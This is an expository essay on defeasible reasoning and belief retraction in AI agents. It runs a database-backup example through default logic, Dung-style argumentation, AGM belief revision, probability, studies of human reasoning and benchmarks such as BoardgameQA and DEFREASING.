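# Defeasible reasoning in AI agents: testing whether they retract conclusions and building agents that do

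## Default assumptions, defeaters and retraction

Defeasible reasoning gives good grounds for a conclusion without guaranteeing it, so further information can justify withdrawing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* calls such an argument "rationally compelling but not deductively valid". For example, someone who reads in a timetable that a train leaves at 9:14 concludes that it will, then drops that conclusion on hearing of a strike. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart introduced the word "defeasible" in the late 1940s, writing about contracts that meet the usual definition but still fail because of some unusual circumstance. Philosophers of knowledge adopted the word from law, and around 1980 AI researchers reached much the same idea in a different way.

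AI agents have made defeasible reasoning a practical concern. An agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue a text) that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages, often over many steps and with a memory that outlasts the session. Nearly everything it does rests on default assumptions, which are conclusions it accepts because they normally hold and there is no known evidence against them. For example, it may assume that the backup ran or that it is working on a test system. An agent can't finish a task without such assumptions, but it can do real harm if it keeps one after the grounds for it have gone. It therefore matters whether the agent retracts the conclusion, meaning that it stops both asserting it and acting on it.

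### The backup example

Suppose a company asks an agent to clear old data out of a database, and the agent considers deleting an old customer table. Deleting it is safe if last night's backup holds a copy. The monitoring dashboard shows green next to the backup job, so the agent concludes that the backup succeeded and adds the deletion to its plan. This is reasonable so far, because green on this dashboard normally means the backup is good.

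Now the agent opens the storage log and finds an entry recording that last night's backup failed. The entry is a defeater, which is information that removes the justification for an earlier conclusion. It is specifically a rebutting defeater, because it supports the opposite conclusion.

Suppose that instead of the log, the agent reads a message from an engineer saying that since Monday the dashboard has shown a cached page, a saved copy of an older screen. The light would be green whether or not last night's backup succeeded, so it is no longer evidence about the backup. The message doesn't suggest that the backup failed, and it may well have succeeded, as most do. The message is an undercutting defeater, which removes the evidence's support for a conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion.

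The American philosopher John Pollock introduced the distinction in 1970, as Prakken and Horty recount in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument*. His favourite example was an object that looks red. Its look is a reason to think it is red, but that reason no longer holds once one notices a red lamp shining on the object, even though the lamp gives no reason to think the object is some other colour.

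The agent should respond differently to the two kinds of defeater. After reading the log, it should treat the backup as failed and run it again. After reading about the cached page, it should draw no conclusion from the dashboard and look for better evidence, such as the log. If it instead reports a failed backup because of the cached page, it has made a mistake, even though it was right to put off the deletion.

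Rebuttal also works in both directions, as Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning*. If the log is a reason to doubt the green light, then the green light is a reason to doubt the log. In Pollock's example, two equally reliable people come into a windowless room, and one says it is raining while the other says it is not. The sensible response is to believe neither. A storage log usually deserves more trust than a dashboard that summarises it, so here the agent should believe the log. Pollock's later systems allow for this by giving reasons different strengths, so that a defeater succeeds only if it is at least as strong as what it attacks. Harder cases require a formal logic to compute the verdict.

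Another message then shows that the engineer had the wrong dashboard in mind, and the cached page was on a different one. The green light is evidence again, so the conclusion that the backup succeeded is justified again without any new evidence for it. This is reinstatement, the return of a conclusion when something defeats its defeater. In Pollock's example, a person who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that some are not. Then Simon, whom the person trusts, warns that Herbert is incompetent, and the first conclusion is reinstated.

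The engineer's correction reinstates the conclusion only if the cached page was the only reason to doubt it. If the agent has since read the failure entry in the log, it should still treat the backup as failed. And if the agent responded to the first message by deleting the green light from its notes, it no longer has the evidence that supported the conclusion.

### Why deduction is different

Deductive logic has no counterpart to default assumptions, defeaters or retraction. It is monotonic, meaning that if a sentence $q$ follows from a set of premises $A$, then $q$ also follows from any set $B$ that contains $A$. McCarthy explains why in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. Each line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines. Adding premises doesn't invalidate any of those lines, so the proof still works.

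Anyone who wants to reject a deductive conclusion therefore has to reject a premise. In the backup example both premises survive. The light is still green, and it is still true that green normally means success; only the conclusion goes. Reasoning in which added information can remove conclusions as well as add them is nonmonotonic, a word that AI researchers use more or less interchangeably with "defeasible". (If the agent had misread the screen and the light was really amber, a premise would be false, and a deductive argument would collapse in just the same way. Theorists of argument call that kind of attack undermining.)

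Writing exceptions into the rule does not fully repair the deduction, because there are always more to add. The rule might become, for example, "if the light is green, the page is live and the log shows no failure, then the backup succeeded". McCarthy's paper opens with a similar case. A rowboat will take someone across a river provided that it has oars and rowlocks, that none of them are broken and that they fit each other. However many conditions are listed, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". McCarthy called this the qualification problem. A related difficulty, the frame problem, arose in the 1960s in programs that make plans. A program that reasons only by deduction needs a separate axiom for each thing that an action leaves unchanged. One such axiom might say that moving a toy block does not change its colour, but even that has exceptions, such as Pollock's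 example of a block with an open can of paint balanced on top.

McCarthy's remedy was a rule that lets a program conjecture that the only obstacles are the ones its facts imply. If its facts don't imply that an oar is missing, it concludes that the boat can be used, and it withdraws that conclusion if a leak is later added to the facts. In the same few years, Ray Reiter proposed another nonmonotonic logic, as did Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle. None of these researchers started from the philosophical literature, and philosophers likewise overlooked the work in AI. In 1979 Pollock worked out what he believed was the first formal theory of defeasible reasoning, but he held it back for years because he knew nothing of AI and thought nobody would be interested.

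McCarthy argued against handling a leak by simply calling it improbable. He said that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before leaks or sea monsters occur to them, so at that point they have no list of possibilities to attach probabilities to. That seems right about where the reasoning starts. The argument is weaker once somebody has mentioned the cached page, because an agent about to delete a table would then benefit from an estimate of how likely the loss is.

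### Being wrong and being out of date

An agent that believes it has a backup from last night may retract that conclusion on learning that the backup failed, which means the conclusion was wrong from the start. It may also retract it after learning that somebody erased the file at noon, although the conclusion was true that morning. The two retractions look alike from outside. Katsuno and Mendelzon (1992), in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, reserved the word "revision" for new information about an unchanging world and "update" for adjusting beliefs to reflect a change in the world.

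Both pieces of news should stop the deletion, but they differ in what else the agent must retract. Suppose the agent reported at nine o'clock that a good backup existed. If the backup failed, the report was false and needs a correction, but if someone erased the backup file at noon, the report was true when the agent wrote it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives an example in which the same sentence, "there is a book on the table", leads to different conclusions. At first, there is either a book or a magazine on the table, but not both. If one learns that the object is a book, one should infer that there is no magazine. If one learns instead that someone has since put a book on the table, one should infer nothing about the magazine. Attaching a time to each belief distinguishes the two cases, because a book at the first moment rules out the magazine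 and a book at the second moment does not. The formal theory of updating, which covers beliefs about a changing world, is less settled than this distinction. In *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II*, Friedman and Halpern (1994) found that Katsuno and Mendelzon's theory of updating depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

Most of the time an agent hears nothing either way and has to presume that things have stayed as they were. Pollock regarded this presumption as indispensable, and also as one that weakens with time. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a condition which holds now will hold one time step later. Pollock gives the probability that it holds after $\Delta t$ steps as

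$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2\rho-1)^{\Delta t}+\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.99$ per day, this comes to about 0.77 after thirty days and 0.57 after a hundred, and it approaches one half as more time passes. The formula assumes that a return to the old state is as likely as a departure from it. That suits a switch that people flip both ways, but an erased backup file does not come back by itself, so the better figure there is $\rho^{\Delta t}$, which is about 0.37 after a hundred days. On either calculation, an old observation becomes weaker evidence even though no defeater has appeared, which makes stale memories (stored statements that were true or justified when written and no longer are) hard to notice.

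### Believing a conclusion and acting on it

McCarthy observed that a program with a plan based on a default assumption might carry it out at once or first look for facts that would change the plan. Its belief is the same in both cases. An agent that sees a green light needs to check more before deleting a table than before drafting a status report, because it can correct the report afterwards.

Pollock explains that in any reasonably expressive logical language, no mechanical procedure can confirm for every sound default conclusion that nothing defeats it. A reasoner that insisted on confirmation would therefore never reach some conclusions it was entitled to. Reasoning also has no natural end, so a reasoner has to act on what it currently believes, and it will sometimes do things that more thought would have prevented. More thought may be enough to overturn a conclusion even without new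 information. For example, the log entry about the failed backup may be among several hundred lines that the agent has already read.

An agent can also notice a defeater without responding to it. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested nine language models in conversations where evidence arrived turn by turn. Several correctly identified an update as weakening their conclusion but did not revise it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between retrieving updated evidence and acting on it, in assistants with long conversation histories with a user. An agent's statement that the backup failed is therefore weak evidence that it has dropped the deletion.

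An agent can also change what it does without retracting a conclusion, and this is harmless. If it pauses the deletion because its user wants to wait until Friday, it keeps its belief about the backup and has no reason to retract it. If it dropped that belief merely because the user objected without giving a reason, the retraction would be unjustified.

### Where an agent holds an assumption

McCarthy argued that ascribing beliefs to a program is often a useful way to analyse its behaviour, even if the program does not work by manipulating sentences. Saying that a language-model agent assumes a backup succeeded means that its output and actions fit that assumption. The assumption can lie in the model's training, the text in its context, a stored memory or a plan under way, and retraction takes a different form in each case.

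The general rule that green means success comes from training, which sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The weights do not change in ordinary use, so the agent cannot remove the rule from them. It can set the rule aside for the case at hand if its input includes a notice that green on this dashboard means only that the job has started. A new session without the notice begins with the old rule. Removing the rule requires further training by the developer.

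At each step the model reads its instructions, the results of its tool calls and its own earlier remarks. If it wrote "backup confirmed, safe to delete" and a later log entry contradicts this, the remark normally stays in the input. Retraction here means that the model's later statements and actions follow the log, so the model must keep giving the log entry priority over a remark it still reads at every step. Long sessions add another risk, because many systems condense older text into a summary. If the summary keeps the confirmation and drops the log entry, the model reads the withdrawn conclusion again without the evidence against it.

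**Stored memory.** Many agents save notes and retrieve them in later sessions. In an example from Chao and colleagues, a user says they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second remark does not contradict the first, and a system that retrieves notes by topic may still retrieve the cycling note when the user asks for a commute plan. To retract a note, an agent has to delete it, rewrite it or mark it as out of date, then do the same for whatever depended on it. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of research on belief change, Almeida and Casals (2026) write that AI systems need a way to identify beliefs that have lost their support and to update the beliefs connected to them, which they consider a basic requirement.

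How far a retraction spreads to other conclusions depends on what the agent's notes contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who both believe that the Liberal Party will back a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob holds the first together with the belief that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Bob stops expecting Smith to vote for it, but Abe still expects her to. Like Abe, an agent whose memory contains only "backup good" has no recorded link that would lead it to drop that conclusion when it learns about the cached page.

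**A plan under way.** A plan may be a list of steps, a script already running, a job scheduled for two in the morning or a task the agent has handed to another agent. It often doesn't record the assumptions behind its steps. For example, it may list "delete customer table" without mentioning the green light that made the step look safe. To retract, the agent has to work out which steps depended on the backup, cancel or suspend the unfinished ones wherever they now are, and undo the finished ones if it can. If it only tells its user at midnight that the backup failed, the scheduled job will still delete the table at two.

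## Working out which conclusion the evidence supports

Judging whether an agent was wrong to leave the two o'clock deletion in place requires knowing what it should have concluded about the backup. A test therefore needs a correct verdict for each item, which is the answer that a stated formal or expert standard assigns to it. The four main formal standards are default logic, argumentation, belief revision and probability. They can easily be made to agree about the failure entry in the log. They are harder to reconcile on the cached page, because the same reply from a model can be right under one standard and wrong under another.

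### Default logic

A rule in Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979) has three parts:

$$\frac{\gamma : \theta}{\tau}$$

If the agent knows $\gamma$, and $\theta$ is consistent with everything it believes, it may conclude $\tau$. In the simplest rule for the dashboard, $\gamma$ is "the light is green", and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are both "the backup is OK". An agent that knows the light is green may then conclude that the backup is OK, provided that this is consistent with everything it believes.

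The phrase "everything it believes" is a complication because it includes conclusions the agent has yet to draw from other rules. Reiter dealt with this by defining an extension, a set of beliefs that passes a particular check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) explains that one first guesses a set $E$, then starts from the facts, adds their logical consequences, and applies every rule whose first part one has already reached and whose consistency condition nothing in $E$ contradicts. If the result is exactly $E$, then $E$ is an extension. With "the light is green" as the only fact, the set containing that fact, "the backup is OK", and whatever follows from them passes. The set containing the fact alone fails because the rule applies and adds "the backup is OK", which is not in the set.

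Now suppose the evaluator enters "the backup failed" as a fact, based on the log. Every extension contains the facts, so "the backup is OK" is no longer consistent with the agent's beliefs. The rule therefore doesn't apply, which is the right result for a rebutting defeater.

If the evaluator enters "the page is cached" instead, the result is wrong. A cached page is perfectly consistent with a good backup, so the rule still applies and the agent keeps its conclusion as though nobody had written to it. The rule needs a longer consistency condition:

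$$\frac{\text{green} : \text{OK} \wedge \neg\text{cached}}{\text{OK}}$$

With this version, the cached page blocks the rule, and the only extension contains neither "OK" nor "failed". The agent can rely on the light without establishing that the page is live, as long as nothing it believes implies otherwise. But the test's author must have thought of caching, or used a catch-all condition such as "nothing is wrong with the dashboard" together with a rule that a cached page counts as something wrong. If two authors told the same story, one using the short rule and the other the long rule, their answer keys would differ on whether the model should retract.

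Entering the cached page as a plain fact also assumes that the engineer is right. A better encoding gives the engineer's message its own rule: if the engineer reports a cached page, and it is consistent to suppose that the page is cached and that the engineer means this dashboard, then the page is cached. When the correction arrives, that rule no longer applies, so "cached" is no longer a conclusion and the green light counts as evidence again. Reinstatement needs no extra mechanism here, because one recomputes the extension from the facts each time.

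### When two rules conflict

Logs are occasionally wrong too, so suppose the evaluator gives the log entry a rule like the light's: if the log records a failure and it is consistent to suppose that the backup failed, then the backup failed. There are now two extensions. In one the backup is OK, which stops the log's rule from applying, and in the other the backup failed, which stops the light's rule from applying.

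Logicians call this pattern the Nixon diamond. Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both. He is a pacifist in one extension but not in the other, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. A cautious or "sceptical" reading accepts only what belongs to every extension, so it draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. A permissive or "credulous" reading accepts whatever belongs to at least one extension, so either answer is available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the permissive reading as a way to lay out the options for someone who will then choose on other grounds, and the cautious reading as a way to find conclusions that nothing contests. An agent about to delete a table needs the cautious reading because it should act only on an uncontested conclusion.

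The evaluator can avoid the stalemate by ranking the rules. In the philosopher John Horty's version of default logic, giving the log's rule priority over the light's leaves only the extension in which the backup failed. The evaluator has to base the ranking on knowledge of the two systems, because the logic doesn't determine it.

The cautious reading still leaves open whether to accept a conclusion that the extensions support for incompatible reasons. Suppose that Quakers are normally doves, Republicans are normally hawks, and both doves and hawks are normally active in politics. Nixon is then politically active in both extensions, but as a dove in one and a hawk in the other. Horty would accept such "floating" conclusions where they are worth the occasional mistake, but avoid them "when the cost of error rises". An agent would face the same problem if a dashboard showed last night's copy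 in Dublin and a log showed the only copy in Frankfurt. Both imply that a copy exists, but at least one must be wrong, and few engineers would delete the original on that basis.

Some sets of rules have no extension, such as a single rule whose conclusion contradicts its own consistency condition. An extension always exists if every rule uses the same sentence for its consistency condition and its conclusion. The short green-light rule meets this requirement but the long one doesn't, so an author who adds exceptions should check that each item still has a verdict.

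### Argumentation

In 1995 Phan Minh Dung proposed a theory that leaves out the content of arguments and keeps only a graph of which argument attacks which. It handles reinstatement neatly. Take three arguments from the backup example:

- A: the light is green, so the backup is OK.
- B: the page is cached, so the light is no evidence about the backup.
- C: the engineer meant another dashboard, so the message gives no reason to think this page is cached.

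C attacks B, and B attacks A. The grounded set, the most cautious selection of acceptable arguments, comes from repeating one step. Given a set $S$ of arguments already accepted, one accepts

$$F(S)=\{x : \text{every attacker of } x \text{ has an attacker in } S\}.$$

1. Start with nothing accepted. C has no attackers, so it qualifies at once. A and B each have an attacker, and no accepted argument attacks it. So $F(\varnothing)=\{C\}$.
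2. With C accepted, A qualifies, because its only attacker is B and C attacks B. B still doesn't, because nothing attacks C. So $F(\{C\})=\{A,C\}$.
3. Another round changes nothing, so the grounded set is $\{A,C\}$ and the backup is OK.

Before the correction arrived, the graph contained only arguments A and B, with B attacking A. The grounded set was then $\{B\}$, so it contained no argument about the backup either way.

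If we add D, "the log records a failure, so the backup failed", A and D attack each other. The grounded set shrinks to $\{C\}$, because A can't enter until an accepted argument attacks D, and only A attacks D. If the evaluator decides the log outranks the light, A's attack on D fails, D enters in the first round, and the grounded set is $\{C,D\}$.

Other ways of selecting arguments from the same graph can give different verdicts, even in ordinary cases. Suppose two colleagues correct the engineer. One says the cached page was on the billing dashboard, the other says it was on the staging dashboard, and there was only one cached page. Their arguments attack each other, and both attack B. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded set is empty and, by that standard, the agent should suspend judgement about the backup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes preferred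 sets, which are as large as possible while containing no internal attacks and countering every attack from outside. There are two here, one for each colleague, and both contain A, so an evaluator who accepts whatever belongs to every preferred set will mark "the backup is OK" as correct.

ASPIC+, a framework built on Dung's theory, adds to his graph an account of where the attacks come from and which of them succeed. It constructs arguments step by step from premises and rules. Preferences between rules determine whether a rebuttal succeeds, but undercutting attacks succeed regardless of preference.

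A preference between rules still has to become a preference between whole arguments. The last-link principle compares only the final default rule in each argument, and the weakest-link principle compares the weakest rule anywhere in each. Suppose the rules have strengths from 1 to 3:

- For a good backup: a forwarded chat message reports that the job finished, so it finished (strength 1). The job finished, so it left a good backup (strength 3).
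- Against: the backup file is much smaller than usual, so the backup is not good (strength 2).

The backup is good under the last-link comparison, which is 3 against 2, but not under the weakest-link comparison, which is 1 against 2. The weakest-link result seems right for a factual chain like this one, because a strong final step can't make up for doubt about whether the job finished. Last-link is easier to defend for rules of conduct, where the final rule is the one that permits or forbids the action.

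An argument that combines two lines of evidence may have two last rules, so ASPIC+ also needs a way to compare sets of rules. Under the "elitist" ordering, a set is weaker than another if one of its rules is weaker than every rule in the other. Under the "democratic" ordering, it is weaker if each of its rules is weaker than some rule in the other. Rules of strengths 1 and 3 lose to a single rule of strength 2 under the elitist ordering but beat it under the democratic one. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) fixes both choices for every item in its benchmark.

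Marilyn Ford pointed out a difference between two kinds of chain that neither link principle captures. If most jobs with a green light finished, and every finished job leaves a good copy, then most jobs with a green light left a good copy. But if every customer-table job is a nightly job, and most nightly jobs leave a good copy, it is possible that no customer-table job has ever left one. Each chain contains one "most" and one "every", so comparing their default rules may well end in a tie.

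### Belief revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of belief change in 1985 that became known as AGM. It treats an agent's beliefs as a set that contains all its own logical consequences, and sets conditions for changing it. The success condition requires the agent to believe a new sentence after revising by it. The minimal change requirement is that the agent otherwise gives up as little as possible, and nothing if the new sentence is consistent with what it already believes.

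An agent that revises by "the backup failed" must therefore believe it and drop "the backup is OK", but it keeps "the light is green". The cached page is again a problem. If the agent had no view about caching, learning that the page is cached is consistent with everything it believes, so minimal change requires it to keep believing that the backup is OK. The short default rule gives the same result.

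The long default rule violates a parallel principle called Rational Monotony, under which an agent that learns something its conclusions did not rule out keeps all those conclusions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the principle controversial and cites a counterexample by Robert Stalnaker. A defender could reply that the agent tacitly believed the page was live, so the message does contradict one of its beliefs. But the result then depends on how the agent ranks situations by plausibility, and since most backups succeed, the most plausible situation with a cached page is still one with a good backup.

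To stop believing that the backup is OK without believing that it failed, the agent needs what AGM calls a contraction. The theory covers how to contract a belief, but it doesn't identify a message about a cached page as a reason to do so. News that only raises a possibility is also hard to handle. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, discuss Alice, who believes she locked her office until Bob tells her that the door might be open. She should suspend judgement without forming a new belief about the door. They show that a common method, in which news reorders situations by plausibility, cannot represent that change. In their alternative, Alice adds situations where the door is open to the ones her beliefs allow. This operation fails many of the AGM conditions.

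Recovery is the most disputed of those conditions. It requires that an agent that gives up a belief and then learns it was true regain every other belief it lost along with it. Suppose the agent believed, solely because of the dashboard, that a backup file existed and was complete. When it hears about the cached page, it gives up the belief that the file exists, and with it the belief that the file is complete. A directory listing then shows a file. Recovery requires the agent to believe again that the file is complete, though the listing is no evidence of that. Sven Ove Hansson made the same objection with the example of a reader who learns about Cleopatra's children from a book that turns out to be a novel.

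The argument for recovery is that without it, the other basic conditions on contraction would let an agent forget everything it had learned whenever it gave up one belief. Makinson also replied that the counterexamples rely on knowing why the agent held each belief, which a bare set of beliefs doesn't record. That reply seems correct, but it counts against using a bare set of beliefs as the standard for an agent, because the reasons for those beliefs matter. Truth maintenance systems are designed to store those reasons.

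AGM covers only what Katsuno and Mendelzon call revision, where the agent learns more about a world that hasn't changed. An update, where the world has changed, needs a different calculation. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one of two sites, Dublin or Frankfurt, holds last night's copy, and then learns that Dublin holds one. If nothing has changed, the agent revises by ruling out "Frankfurt only", and concludes that Frankfurt has no copy. If someone has just written a copy to Dublin, the agent updates by changing each possible situation separately, and as little as possible, so that Dublin has a copy. "Dublin only" stays as it is and "Frankfurt only" becomes "both", so the agent can't tell whether Frankfurt has a copy. A test item that gives only the sentence "Dublin holds a copy" has two defensible verdicts, because it doesn't specify whether the world changed.

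### Probability

Suppose that 98 per cent of nightly backups succeed, and that the light is green after 99 per cent of the successful ones and 5 per cent of the failed ones. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P(\text{OK}\mid\text{green})=\frac{0.98\times0.99}{0.98\times0.99+0.02\times0.05}\approx0.999.$$

A cached page is equally likely to show green whether the conclusion is true or false, so the probability of the conclusion returns to 0.98. The conclusion is still likely, but the page no longer supports it.

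The agent should now keep the conclusion "the backup is OK" if its cut-off is a probability of 0.95, and retract it if the cut-off is 0.99. For deciding whether to delete the table, comparing expected losses works better than a cut-off. The chance of having no good backup has risen from about 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent. If losing the table would be 200 times as bad as having to run the backup again, the expected loss from deleting at once has risen from about a fifth of the loss from rerunning the backup to four times that loss. The agent should therefore run the backup again before deleting the table, even though last night's is probably fine.

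The same method can measure how strong the log is as evidence. Suppose the log records a failure after 90 per cent of failed backups and, by mistake, after one in a thousand successful ones, and that its errors are independent of the light's. If the light is green and the log records a failure, the probability of a good backup is 0.52. If the agent then learns that the page is cached, the probability falls to 0.05, whereas without the log entry the same discovery lowered it by only two percentage points.

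Using a probability cut-off as a general rule for accepting conclusions is risky. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three quarters of a group are native speakers of German, and two thirds of those speakers were born in Germany, but only half of the whole group were. Someone who accepts anything more likely than not would accept both steps and conclude that a given member of the group was born in Germany, even though the chance of that is only one half. Higher cut-offs fail in the same way over longer chains of steps, which are common in agents' plans.

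### Where the verdicts differ

The table compares the standards on the backup example, using the long default rule and the figures above.

| News after the green light | Default logic | Grounded set | AGM revision | Probability of a good backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | OK | OK | OK (an existing belief) | 0.999 |
| Log records a failure | Failed if the log outranks the light; otherwise no conclusion on the cautious reading | Failed if the log outranks the light; otherwise no conclusion | Failed, if the agent accepts the log | 0.52 |
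| Page is cached | No conclusion | No conclusion | OK, if the agent had no view about caching | 0.98 |
| Page is cached, then the correction | OK | OK | Depends on the plausibility ranking | 0.999 |

The methods disagree less about the cached page than they appear to. "No conclusion" means that the agent no longer has an acceptable argument based on the light, while 0.98 is the probability that the backup succeeded anyway. Adding a default rule that nightly backups normally succeed would restore "OK" in default logic too. The verdict in that row therefore depends on whether the author lets the model use its general knowledge of backups.

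### How people answer

Researchers justified nonmonotonic logic largely by pointing to how well people reason with defaults, so human answers might help settle disputes over which conclusion the evidence supports. In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published 25 benchmark problems with the answers that researchers generally accepted. Elio and Pelletier (1993), in *Human Benchmarks on AI's Benchmark Problems*, gave everyday versions of four of them to 80 psychology students. In one, electric drills are normally in the utility cabinet, the Craftsman drill is on the workbench, and the question is where the Black & Decker drill is. The accepted answer is the cabinet, because the location of the Craftsman drill should have no bearing on where the other drill is.

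Students gave the textbook answer 58.5 per cent of the time. They gave it 76 per cent of the time when the story neither specified how the exception broke the rule nor added similarities between the two objects, and 45 per cent when it did both. *On Reasoning with Default Rules and Exceptions* (Elio and Pelletier, 1996) reports a follow-up with 69 students that examined which similarities matter. Students were told that medical journals are usually in the health sciences library but that one of two such journals is kept in a reading room, and were asked where the other is. They applied the default in 70 per cent of answers when they knew of no similarity and in 54 per cent when the similarities were superficial, such as matching blue covers. They applied it in 45 per cent when the similarities could explain the exception, for instance because both journals were expensive and copies had gone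 missing. With 23 students in each condition, the evidence for this trend is modest.

The students who departed from the textbook in that last condition may have given a better answer than the textbook's. If one database's backup failed because the disk was full, an agent has good reason to doubt the backup of another database on the same disk. Other results look more like mistakes. In pilot data from 1993, about 90 per cent of participants concluded from a set of default rules that birds other than ostriches fly, but only 53 per cent did so when the rules also mentioned that bats fly. Half of the participants took a position on whether Republican Quakers are pacifists, and those who did were evenly split between yes and no.

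Elio and Pelletier also asked some students what a robot should conclude. On two of the four problems, students answered "can't tell" more often for the robot than for a person, and Elio and Pelletier suggested that the students might believe robots should be cautious. But on the other two, students applied the default more often for the robot, so the evidence that they generally prefer cautious robots is weak.

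People also reject inferences that are valid in ordinary deductive logic. *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect* describes an experiment Ruth Byrne published in 1989. Participants were told that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has an essay to write. Virtually all of them accepted that she will study late. When Byrne added "if the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38 per cent did. Nothing in the story suggests that the library will close, so a default reasoner who treats closure as an exception would still draw the conclusion. The extra sentence seems to have made participants treat the library staying open as an unmet condition. An agent that reacted this way to every possible exception someone mentioned would rarely finish a task.

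Pelletier and Elio (1997), in *What should default reasoning be, by default?*, criticised theorists for appealing to human skill while relying on their own intuitions. The criticism is fair, but the majority human answer would be a poor standard for deciding whether an agent should delete a database table. Human answers are more useful for finding test items whose answer key omits something a sensible person would consider.

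### What a test has to declare

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) scored 28 models against expert judgements rather than human data, and took no position on whether people ought to reason as those judgements prescribe. It counts "no conclusion follows" as the correct answer to the Nixon diamond, so readers who prefer a permissive reading can see where their scoring would differ.

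For the cached page, a usable declaration could be short. The author might state that the light and the engineer's message are facts, that the engineer may be mistaken, and that the light stops being evidence if there is an undefeated reason to think the page is cached. The author would add that the model must not use the general success rate of backups, that nothing has changed since last night, that the reading is cautious, and that "can't tell" is an allowed answer. The model should then stop asserting that the backup succeeded, but should not assert that it failed. If the model is allowed to use the success rate, "it probably succeeded" is also correct.

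Test items with conflicting evidence need a ranking of the sources. In ASPIC+, they also need a link principle and, where arguments have several last rules, a set ordering. Probabilistic items need base rates and error rates, and if the model has to act, they also need the consequences of each action. The test author should score the action separately from the stated belief. A model that replies "the backup probably succeeded" and then runs the backup again before deleting anything has handled the risk correctly, even if its reply is wrong under a strict answer key.

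## Choosing a benchmark of default reasoning

Most published tests of default reasoning put the facts, the rules and any exception in one prompt, and the model answers once. In the backup example, the model would see the green light and the message about the cached page together, then be asked whether the backup succeeded. A model that gets this wrong is unlikely to retract the conclusion when the message arrives halfway through a task. But it might still fail to retract even if it passes the test, since the test never requires it to give up a conclusion it has already reached.

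### The older sets

Rachel Rudinger and colleagues published the δ-NLI dataset in 2020. Each item gives a model a situation, a tentative conclusion and one further sentence, which the model classifies as strengthening or weakening the conclusion. For example, an item might describe two people in a kitchen, conclude that they are cooking dinner, and add that their new stove is still in its box. The items are in natural language and the labels are human judgements, but "weakens" covers both rebutting and undercutting defeaters, so the dataset can't test whether a model distinguishes them.

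LogicNMR (2022), by Yeliang Xiu and colleagues, uses explicit default rules and adds facts as updates. In an item in this style, a model might be told that cats are friendly unless they are known to be hungry, that Tom is a cat, and that Tom is hungry, then asked whether Tom is friendly. The rules determine whether the answer is true, false or unknown. LogicBench (2024), by Mihir Parmar and colleagues, covers deductive logic as well as default reasoning. In one type of default item, a rule covers two objects, one of them is an exception, and the other has an irrelevant feature, such as its colour. Each item's logical pattern determines the answer.

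*BoardgameQA* (Kazemi, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) contains puzzles about animals playing a board game. In one, the frog has 81 dollars, the lion has 48 and the dog has 3. If the frog has more money than the lion and the dog combined, it builds a power plant near the cat's green fields. But anything that attacks those fields does not build a power plant near them, and this rule has priority over the first. The frog has more than the others' combined 51 dollars and nothing shows that it attacked the fields, so it builds the power plant. If it had only 50 dollars, the correct answer would be "unknown".

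A program builds each puzzle by working backwards from its answer, adding rules, opposing rules and priorities. To make a puzzle whose answer is "unknown", it alters the puzzle until a solver for defeasible logic can no longer derive an answer either way.

The models of 2023 did badly, and their accuracy fell as the share of conflicts rose. Google's PaLM, which was given only a few worked examples, struggled even with one-step puzzles. Conflicts were slightly harder when the rule with priority opposed the conclusion, as in the frog puzzle, because the model then had to establish that this rule did not apply. Kazemi and colleagues also checked 50 proofs per model by hand and found that models often reached the right answer through a wrong proof.

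Tachmazidis, Batsakis and Antoniou (2024), in *Benchmarking Defeasible Reasoning with Large Language Models*, removed real-world content altogether. Their items concern an invented species, the Arkon, and individuals with code names. A short one, with the codes simplified, runs as follows:

- A1 is typically an Arkon.
- If A2 is an Arkon, then typically A1 is not an Arkon.
- A0 is typically an Arkon.
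- If A1 is an Arkon, then typically A0 is not an Arkon.

Nothing suggests that A2 is an Arkon, so A1 is one. The last rule then conflicts with the third statement, and neither has priority over the other. The verdicts come from defeasible logic, which proves neither that A0 is an Arkon nor that it isn't.

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 25 of 32 such questions correctly. Six of its seven errors came from the two sets of rules in which at least some conflicts had no priority to settle them. It made no mistakes when every conflict had a priority. The seventh error occurred when the statements were in random order, and GPT-4o used a rule that was not in the prompt. Thirty-two answers from one model is a small sample, but the errors suggest that GPT-4o tends to choose a side when it should draw no conclusion.

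### Rules stated as generalisations

People rarely write "typically" into their rules. They say that birds fly, or that green means the backup worked. Linguists call such sentences generics, and two benchmarks from 2025 use them. Emily Allaway and Kathleen McKeown's DEFREASING tests whether a kind of thing inherits the properties of the wider kind it belongs to. For example, birds fly and sparrows are birds, so sparrows normally fly. The correct answers in DEFREASING come from a small number of default reasoning rules.

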